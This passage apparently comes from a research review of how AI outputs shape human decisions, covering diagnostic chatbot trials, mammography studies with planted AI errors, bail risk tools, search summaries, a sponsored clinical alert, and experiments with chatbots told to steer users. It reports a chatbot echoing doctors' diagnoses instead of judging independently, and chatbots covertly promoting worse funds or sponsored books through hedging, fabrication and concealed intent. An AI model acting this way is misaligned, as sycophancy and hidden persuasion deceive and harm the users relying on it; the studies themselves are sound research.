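Timing is more complicated with a chatbot because the doctor's answer can also influence the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they suggested three diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own assessment with theirs. One group of 27 doctors consulted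 it from the outset. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted their answers into the system with the case and reconsidered.

Doctors scored 75 percent on average before seeing the AI's opinion, 82 percent when it came second and 85 percent when it came first. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The review by Jackson and colleagues included one study of order, which also found better performance when the AI's advice came first.

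These results don't rule out anchoring. The AI alone had a median score of 89.5 percent, so doctors who relied on it more would tend to do better whether or not they had good reason to trust it. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent. The best order depends on how accurate the doctor and the system are, and on whether each can catch the other's mistakes.

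A second opinion has to be independent to catch a mistake. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI was given the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases. When it was given only the case, in just 3 percent of cases did its list include all three diagnoses that a doctor in the other group had given for the same case. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

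The system was supposed to list five diagnoses, so when it included all three of the doctor's, at most two could be new. Goodman, Yi and Morgan warned about this kind of sycophancy in summaries. The comparison was small and the team thought of it only after reading the transcripts, but a gap of 45 points is hard to explain by chance. Telling the model to ignore text already in the prompt was not enough, but software could avoid the problem by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

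### Planted errors in mammograms

Neither of these experiments controlled when the AI was wrong, but a 2026 study in *European Radiology* did. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led the study. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Without telling them, the researchers had moved 30 percent of the AI's ratings up or down by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the results.

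When the AI's category came first, the radiologists followed the altered category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 percent). When they recorded their own category first, they changed a correct answer to the altered category in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent). The researchers called the first error automation bias and the second anchoring-related revision.

Order therefore made almost no difference, and recording an answer first protected radiologists much less than the veterinary experiment might suggest. But the two rates measure slightly different things. When the AI's answer comes first, a radiologist who would have chosen the neighbouring category anyway also counts as following the AI. The revisions are better evidence of influence because the radiologist had already recorded the correct category.

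Collins's objection to the word "anchoring" applies to those revisions too, since the radiologists had no reason to suspect tampering. It would matter whether they looked at the image again or simply deferred. Another 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked trainee radiologists why they changed their answers. When they changed a category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Checking the image again is an ordinary way to use advice, but becoming more confident without checking is closer to automation bias.

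In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The supposed AI gave the correct category for the first 10 mammograms, to establish its credibility, and the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The experiment shows how much a trusted system's errors can reduce doctors' accuracy, but the first 10 suggestions had given participants a good reason to trust it.

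Experience also seemed to help in Pesapane's study. The least experienced radiologists followed the altered category in 41.7 percent of AI-first readings and the most experienced in 30.0 percent, but each group had only two people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms made inexperienced readers much more suspicious that a brain scan showed an aneurysm, but had no such effect on very experienced readers. But in the review by Jackson and colleagues, five of the ten studies that examined this question found that experts followed AI advice less often, and the other five found no clear relationship.

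### What the heatmaps changed

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. When Pesapane's radiologists saw one with the AI's category, they followed the altered category in 17.8 percent of AI-first readings, compared with 36.1 percent without a heatmap. Wrong revisions fell from 33.9 to 17.2 percent. The improvement for AI-first readings was smaller in the adjusted analysis, with an odds ratio of 0.56 compared with 0.38 from the raw counts.

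Part of the improvement could come from practice, because the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice before they saw the heatmaps in the last round. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot. If the researchers changed only the category and left the model's heatmap as it was, the two would sometimes have contradicted each other, for example when a low category appeared beside a brightly coloured lump. When a model makes a genuine error, the same faulty calculation produces both, so they may agree. Testing heatmaps on a model's own errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

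Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found 13 that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Estimating tumour cells

When an answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts repeated the task two weeks later with an AI prediction on screen. Each time, they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images. The researchers then found the combination of the earlier estimate and the AI's prediction that best matched the later estimate:

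> estimate with AI ≈ 0.55 × estimate without AI + 0.44 × AI prediction + a constant

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring. But they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable for sound, independent advice. By that standard, the experts did not rely on the AI too much, and the result fits ordinary use of advice at least as well as it fits anchoring.

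The experiment may overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without it. Suppose an image contains 30 percent tumour cells and the AI predicts 32. An expert says 50 at first and, two weeks later, ignores the AI, looks more carefully and says 38. The expert has moved 12 of the 18 points towards the AI's figure, which gives a weight of advice of 0.67 even though the AI had no effect. A second look and a good prediction both tend to be closer to the truth than a poor first estimate. A group that made both estimates without AI would show how much of the 0.44 comes from taking a second look.

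The same problem affects the comparison of good and bad advice. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts may have recognised poor predictions but failed to ignore them completely. However, some of the difference would appear even if nobody had looked at the predictions.

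Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues see this as stronger anchoring, but hurried experts also had more reason to use the AI, because their average error without it rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. If the AI were as accurate as an unhurried expert and its errors were unrelated to the expert's, the best weight would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56, almost the same increase as in the experiment.

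Average error fell from about 14.4 points without AI to 12.0 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 cases, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold, going from right to wrong in 38 and from wrong to right in 29. The difference could be chance, and some experts would have switched on a second look anyway. Even so, the result shows how a system can reduce average error without improving clinical decisions that depend on a threshold.

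### Setting drug doses

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 of 24 patient cases and chose a rate for intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases showed only the patient's details. Others also showed the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested doses, or those suggested doses with a list of the factors that had most influenced the system.

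| Extra information | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were significant in both AI conditions but not when doctors were shown other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation made no clear difference. Doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to how closely they followed the AI, so asking doctors about a system's influence is a poor way to measure it.

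The table doesn't establish that doctors trusted the AI more than they trusted their colleagues. The colleagues' doses were real and differed from the AI's, so the AI may have suggested larger changes. Suppose colleagues suggest 100 ml more than a doctor would have given and the AI suggests 200 ml more. If the doctor moves 70 ml towards the colleagues and 90 ml towards the AI, the AI has caused the larger change, but the doctor has given it less weight (0.45 against 0.70). The averages also count increases and decreases alike, so random variation between doctors can raise them.

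The experiment shows that a suggested dose can change a prescription, but not that doctors anchored on it. Doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis, and the researchers had no correct answer to compare with, so a doctor who changed a dose by 90 ml might have corrected a mistake or made one. Prescriptions also varied more between doctors when the suggested dose was higher than they would normally give, and less when it was lower. A hospital therefore can't count on such a system to make treatment more uniform.

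A clearer test of anchoring would use a number that doctors know they should disregard, such as the outdated admission score in the invented heart case. Researchers could show some doctors both that score and the current estimate, and others only the current estimate, then ask both groups to judge the risk and choose a treatment. Comparing the groups' treatment choices would show whether any shift in their risk estimates affected treatment.

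### Errors that are too common and cases that are too simple

Planted errors make bias easier to measure but exaggerate how often it causes harm. Pesapane's team altered 30 percent of the AI's categories, far more than a working system should get wrong, and half of the mammograms showed cancer. Where the team left the AI's category unchanged, doctors' accuracy rose from 86.2 percent without AI to 90.1 percent with AI and heatmaps.

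Whether AI with heatmaps helps radiologists overall depends on how often it is wrong. As a rough calculation, suppose it adds 3.9 correct readings per 100 when its category is right and causes 17.8 wrong ones per 100 when its category is wrong. If it is wrong 30 percent of the time, radiologists gain 2.7 correct readings per 100 and lose 5.3. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, they gain 3.7 and lose 0.9. On these figures, the system does more good than harm if it is wrong less than about 18 percent of the time.

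The calculation assumes that radiologists would follow wrong categories just as often if errors were rarer. They might follow them more often, since radiologists who rarely see a mistake have less reason to check. The calculation also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

The tasks were also simpler than clinical work. The doctors in Everett's study were given the history, examination and test results, while a doctor on a ward has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Those in Nagendran's study could not watch how a patient responded to a dose before setting the next one. Doctors who use the same system for months may learn when it tends to fail, or they may stop checking it. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, two took place in real clinical settings and only one followed how doctors' decisions with AI changed over time.

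## Deployed systems: courts, hospitals and search engines

American bail courts provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to decision-support outputs at work. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial and whether they must first deposit money with the court. Judges make these decisions every day, their mistakes can put people in jail, and they may face public anger if someone they release commits a crime. Experiments with written cases rarely reproduce that pressure. But researchers seldom control what a working judge sees, so they often rely on a change in the law that gives similar defendants different outputs.

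### From a score to a recommended action

From March 2011 to mid-2013, court officers in Kentucky scored each defendant with a checklist of 12 questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, while prior misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a settled local address each added 2 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer gave the judge the risk label over the phone, but not the total.

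A defendant to whom all four of those items applied had 13 points and a "moderate" label. A prior felony conviction would have added one point and changed the label to "high". The judge could not see that the defendant was one point short of "high", or that another "moderate" defendant had only 6 points.

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Risk scores alone can't determine the cut-off, which depends on how many mistaken releases a state will accept to avoid jailing people unnecessarily. Kentucky's legislators wanted fewer people in jail, and their recommendation covered 90 percent of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched existing practice.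 The legislators were steering judges openly and for a stated public purpose.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, keeps risk scores separate from recommendations. It uses age, criminal history and the current charge to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violence. A local formula then combines these results with the area's laws, policies and resources to recommend an action (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). The same person could therefore get identical scores but different recommendations in two counties.

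### Kentucky: the same score, with and without advice

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. The checklist stayed the same during the study period, and judges could already hear the risk label before the law changed. If recommendations affect judges only by conveying how risky a defendant is, adding one to a label they already had should have made no difference.

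The data covered about 131,000 initial bail decisions. Albright left out offences for which the same law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that requirement would have changed the mix of defendants. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, from a base of 31 percent.

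Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-offs. Those with 13 and 14 points posed almost the same risk, but after the law only those with 13 got a recommendation for release. Defendants with 13 points also had a different label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the earlier gap in judges' decisions from the later one should remove their effect.

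| Cut-off | What differs on the lower-risk side | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Label and, after the law, recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper cut-off, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this was an increase of about 40 percent relative to that rate.

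The law also required judges to consider the label, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who had not used labels before. Crossing the lower cut-off changes the label but never the recommendation, so the gap there can be used to check this. Before the law, that gap was about 80 percent of its later size, which suggests that judges had already been using labels in about 80 percent of cases. Albright calculated that the label's own effect at the upper cut-off was at most 8.1 points. If that effect was new in a fifth of cases, it explains at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

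In absolute terms, that is about five more releases without money bail for every 100 defendants near the cut-off. The range is also uncertain, because the data covered less than three months before the law and the change at the lower cut-off was not statistically significant. The 80 percent figure could therefore be far from the true value.

Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points, so a judge hardly needed a label to see that they were low risk. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from a base of 66 percent.

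### Why the judges complied

Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge's mistake is visible only when the judge has been lenient, as McKay points out. Nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. If a released defendant commits one and the law had recommended release, the judge can pass some of the blame to the legislature.

This explanation is hard to distinguish from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which departing from a recommendation makes a mistake feel worse, because court records would show more releases in either case. The judge in the earlier example gave a mistaken release a weight of 3 and detained anyone with more than a 25 percent chance of reoffending. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a mistaken release, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40 percent. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model,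 it rises to 43 percent.

The judges may also have had other motives for following the recommendation. To overrule it, they had to give the officer a reason, even if only a couple of words such as "flight risk", and a judge deciding a case in a few minutes might accept the default to save the effort. Others may have believed that elected lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy, which would not be a bias. The Kentucky data are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than convey risk, but they don't show that it worked as a psychological reference point. A version of Albright's abstract published with the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis refers more broadly to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would cover several of these motives.

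Other evidence also suggests that accountability matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. An approaching election doesn't make an algorithm more accurate, so the judges were probably responding to public scrutiny. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and similarly concluded that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. Laboratory studies of risk scores largely miss such motives because participants have no voters or colleagues to answer to.

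### The return to old habits

Megan Stevenson had studied the same Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. She found that the law changed how judges set bail, but the changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. The law also only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

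Albright's 15-point rise is a better guide to how far the law changed judges' decisions, while this four-point rise is a better guide to how far it reduced the jail population. The two measures differ because a judge who drops a demand for money doesn't free defendants who would have paid it anyway.

The erosion is evidence against the idea that judges complied only to avoid blame, because the law offered the same protection in later years. Judges may have paid more attention to the recommendation when it was new. They may also have become more cautious after seeing what happened to the people they released, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose. If the recommendation served as a reference point, it competed with an older one, the bail that a judge would usually have set in such a case. Researchers who study a tool for only a few weeks could mistake a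 temporary change for a permanent one.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the PSA risk assessment for every case but provided the printout only when the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 first hearings from the first year of this randomised trial. The main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. Defendants received a signature bond in 74.8 percent of cases without the printout and 74.4 percent with it.

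Those averages conceal movement in opposite directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including recommendations that the court never saw. Their counts give these rates of agreement:

| PSA recommendation | Decision agreed, no printout | Decision agreed, with printout |
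|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout raised agreement by 5.6 points overall. Because of it, some defendants avoided cash bail and others had to pay it, so the overall bail rate barely changed. A study of that rate alone would have missed the printout's influence.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved if released on a signature bond. Randomisation partly solves this. Suppose each group contains the same unknown number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the court gives signature bonds to 60 of them in one group and 63 in the other, it has made three fewer unnecessary demands for cash in the second group, whatever the unknown number is. Researchers can observe the opposite mistake directly,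 when someone given a signature bond then offends. With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate when the court had the printout.

Following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have produced more errors than the human decisions did, at least for missed court dates and violent crime. The PSA tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have offended. If its recommendations had influenced judges more strongly, their decisions could therefore have been worse.

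*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, covers the full period. Defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, for example, received signature bonds in 45 percent of cases with the printout and 58 percent without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28 percent of all defendants in the printout group were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent in the other group, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

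The team's best guess is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and that bail deterred hardly anyone. It estimates that the type of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. An output can therefore influence decisions without affecting the results that officials track, though having to find $500 is still a real cost to a defendant.

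Dane County's printout was a weak reference point at best, since the court was free to ignore the recommendation and departed from it in about a quarter of the cases where the printout was available. The effect of the recommendation also can't be separated from that of the scores, because both were on the same sheet. Prosecutors and defence lawyers had the sheet too, so part of the effect may have come through their arguments. According to the interim report by Greiner and colleagues, bail amounts and types varied less when the printout was available, but either a shared starting point or shared information would produce that pattern.

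A sister trial in four Utah counties avoids one of these problems. Judges there decided from written files in an online system, without a hearing, and *Triage Score* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained those files. The files help researchers separate the PSA's influence from that of the police account of the arrest.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. Much of the difference between this conclusion and Albright's 30 to 40 percent comes from expressing a change of about five percentage points relative to a low base. The shift in Dane County was also about five percentage points. Courts change their decisions in some close cases in response to a recommendation and decide most of the others as they would have anyway.

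### Hospital summaries

Companies sometimes defend a flawed output by saying it is only one of many pieces of information that professionals consider. Albright gives the example of a company that did so after its software for referring patients to extra care turned out to be racially biased. Kentucky's judges had other information too, but the recommendation still changed their decisions. Health workers may share the judges' fear of blame. Albright cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting a student go once a system had rated the student high risk.

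There is less evidence of this kind about generated summaries. A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* examined AI-drafted hospital course summaries, which describe a patient's stay for whoever provides care next, across 384 discharges. Doctors used the AI's text in 57 percent of them, so the drafts were useful enough to keep in a working hospital. But a doctor may keep a draft because it saves time or sounds right, so this rate of use doesn't show that the drafts were balanced.

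The study measured errors and the burden on doctors, but did not test whether the summaries changed later decisions. A summary could pass a check for errors and still open with an outdated risk estimate, as in the invented heart case. The doctor who signs the summary has usually treated the patient and may notice if something important is missing. The family doctor who receives it a week later knows much less about the hospital stay and is more likely to be influenced by what comes first.

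A hospital could study how the framing of a patient summary affects later care without giving anyone false information. It could prepare two accurate summaries of each stay, for example one that opens with the unresolved problems and one that opens with the treatments that worked, and send one at random. Researchers would then compare the tests, prescriptions and referrals that followed. Doctors would first need to agree that both versions were safe, so the study could not test the most worrying kinds of slant.

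### Search summaries and unopened sources

The experiment by Xu and colleagues showed that a one-sided search summary can shift opinions even when the opposing evidence is on the same page. Outside the laboratory, most people don't open that evidence. The Pew Research Center analysed the March 2025 browsing data of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to Google search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source linked within the summary in only 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

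Pew did not assign summaries at random, so they don't account for all of the gap between 8 and 15 percent. Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not need to open another page, while someone who types the name of a bank usually wants its website. The data are from early 2025, and search pages have changed since.

The 1 percent click rate matters more for detecting slant, and it doesn't depend on the comparison. A reader who stops at the summary can spot a claim that conflicts with what they already know, but can't tell that the source spent three paragraphs on harms that the summary left out. The links therefore offer little protection in practice, although they let journalists and auditors check the summaries. Readers who rarely click are behaving sensibly if the summaries are usually accurate, because opening every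 source would defeat the purpose of a summary.

### A clinical alert with a hidden sponsor

Court records and browsing data show what people did, but rarely what the designer intended. The prosecution of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco maker of electronic health records software, did reveal intent. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in return for using its software to influence doctors' prescriptions. News reports identified the manufacturer as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included the payments.

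A payment of nearly $1 million bought a clinical decision support alert, a message that appears while a doctor is working in a patient's record. According to a 2020 Bloomberg investigation, a pop-up asked about the patient's pain level, and a menu then listed possible treatments, from referral to a pain specialist to an opioid prescription. The alert ran from 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

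Practice Fusion had similar arrangements with other drug companies. According to the Department of Justice, it let sponsors help choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and sometimes draft its wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion also promoted the extra sales sponsors could expect. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets certain conditions. The company paid over $26 million of the total in criminal fines and forfeiture.

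The opioid alert influenced doctors mainly through presentation, which it could do without containing a false statement. It brought up pain in visits that might have been about something else, and it placed opioids among the routine options. Doctors had good reason to trust it because such alerts normally exist to promote good care, and hiding the sponsor removed their reason to discount it. The alert therefore relied on deception about its source as well as on any bias in how doctors respond to prompts and menus. Prosecutors did not need to separate the two, because the offence was taking money to promote a drug, regardless of how the alert affected doctors' thinking.

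Practice Fusion's alert is the closest documented case to the deliberate exploitation of a bias through a deployed, high-stakes system, but it followed fixed rules and was not a summary written by a language model. There appears to be no public case of a hospital, court or vendor designing an AI-generated summary to exploit a known bias. This absence is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The alert looked the same to thousands of doctors for almost three years, and the arrangement behind it became public through a criminal investigation, not because doctors recognised the slant. A generated summary is different for every patient, so a doctor would have even less chance of noticing a pattern.

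## Experiments in which the system is told to steer

The Practice Fusion case shows that a company will pay to steer doctors, but a criminal settlement doesn't measure how many decisions an alert changed. Experimenters can measure this by giving an AI system a hidden goal and comparing its users' choices with those of people who had an honest system or no system. Most of these experiments use chatbots, and the participants are members of the public choosing investments, books or clothes.

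### Two funds, one of them always worse

To count how often steering harms people, researchers need a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice between two investment funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. In each of six periods, online participants received 100 units of play money and decided how much to pay into a fund. They then chose between Fund A, which charged 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, and Fund B, which charged 6 units from each payment and 3 percent of the final value.

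> payout = (payment − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

Market growth multiplies both payouts equally, so it can't change which fund pays a given person more, and a taste for risk can't justify choosing the worse one. For someone paying in 50 units, fund A leaves 48 × 0.91, or 43.7, before growth, and fund B leaves 44 × 0.97, or 42.7. For someone paying in 100 units, fund A leaves 89.2 and fund B leaves 91.2. Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units, and fund B is better from 67.

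Participants settled their payment before they saw the exact fees. Most of them then consulted an adviser, which in two groups was a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed the chatbot to promote one randomly chosen fund but gave it no arguments or tactics. When they simply asked the model which fund was better, it was right 99 percent of the time.

Without advice, 63.7 percent of participants chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each adviser.

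| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, described as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Across both versions, 61 percent of participants chose correctly, so a study of the average alone would have found almost no effect.

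The human advisers earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Lay advisers still had less influence than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 when promoting the worse one. Professional advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence, though only 200 investors consulted one. When the advice favoured the worse fund, the difference between professionals and chatbots was not significant.

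Participants had little reason to check the arithmetic because the stakes were tiny. At the index's expected growth, choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested everything about 6 pence, and it cost nobody more than about 9 pence on average. A saver choosing a pension fund has much more to lose and may take more care, although Greubel and colleagues cite several studies in which real investors also bought funds when better ones were available.

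### A bookshop with sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, separated the effect of where a product appears from the effect of what a chatbot says about it. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so if sponsorship had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

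One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that showed its suggestions in a row, with the sponsored books first. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
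| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Top placement on the search page had no detectable effect, and moving from search to chat added only a few points, which could be chance. The instruction to persuade more than doubled the sponsored books' share, and the five models were about equally persuasive. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, however, models differed widely in how often they recommended a sponsored flight. The instructions in that audit left the models some choice, so models may differ more in how readily they favour a sponsor than in how well they can persuade people on its behalf.

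Unlike the worse fund, sponsored books were on average as suitable as the alternatives, because the software picked them at random from the books that matched the customer's request. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction. But most people may not have cared much which book they got, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book they had just picked from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

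The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of people who kept the book barely changed in the search group but fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, so at least some people minded being steered.

Steering can also cost shoppers money. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than people who used ordinary search. Those who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to promote more expensive products spent the most, over a euro more than the search group. The more expensive items did not have better customer ratings, though ratings are a crude measure of clothing quality.

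The instructions probably don't account for all of that extra euro. According to Zac and Gal, chatbots draw attention to established brands, which often cost more, while shopping sites tend to show best-sellers first. Plain ChatGPT and Gemini therefore raised spending without being told to. Comparing the altered ChatGPT with the plain one, instead of with search, would show how much the steering added.

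### How the chatbots promoted a book

Salvi and colleagues identified 11 strategies in the conversations and had three language models check every book description for them. Six of the strategies make a book more appealing and five make it less appealing.

| Strategy | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Uses superlatives or emotional language that the catalogue entry doesn't support |
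| Social proof | Gives the book's popularity as a reason to read it |
| Personalisation | Connects the book to tastes the customer has mentioned |
| Embellishment | Makes plausible claims about the book's reception that the catalogue can't confirm |
| Hard fabrication | Makes favourable claims that the catalogue contradicts |
| Sponsorship legitimisation | Presents the sponsorship as a sign of quality |
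| Active hedging | Adds caveats or warnings that dampen interest |
| Understated description | Describes the book in a flat, minimal way |
| Negative contrast | Compares the book unfavourably with another suggestion |
| Negative embellishment | Makes plausible but unconfirmed claims that readers disliked the book |
| Negative fabrication | Makes unfavourable claims that the catalogue contradicts |

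When told to persuade, the chatbots praised sponsored books in exaggerated terms 96 percentage points more often than other books, and tied them to the customer's tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats to the other books 55 points more often and described them flatly 42 points more often. Sponsored books got about 67 more words each. Provably false praise was rare, with a gap of only 3 points between sponsored and other books.

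The chatbot's treatment of the rival books was the best predictor of success. Other things being equal, a chatbot that hedged about every rival book but no sponsored book was about 21 points more likely to succeed than one that hedged equally about both. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personalisation. Exaggerated praise had no clear link to success, probably because nearly every conversation contained it.

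These figures are correlations, because the chatbots chose their strategies as each conversation developed. A customer with vague tastes, for example, might give a chatbot more chances to talk down the alternatives and also be easier to persuade.

When told to hide their intent, the chatbots mostly stopped giving rival books flat descriptions (the gap fell from 42 to 8 points) and relied less on personalisation and caveats. This removed about three-fifths of the influence that persuasion had added to placement. A seller who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has to give up some sales, but the chatbots that hid their intent still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone.

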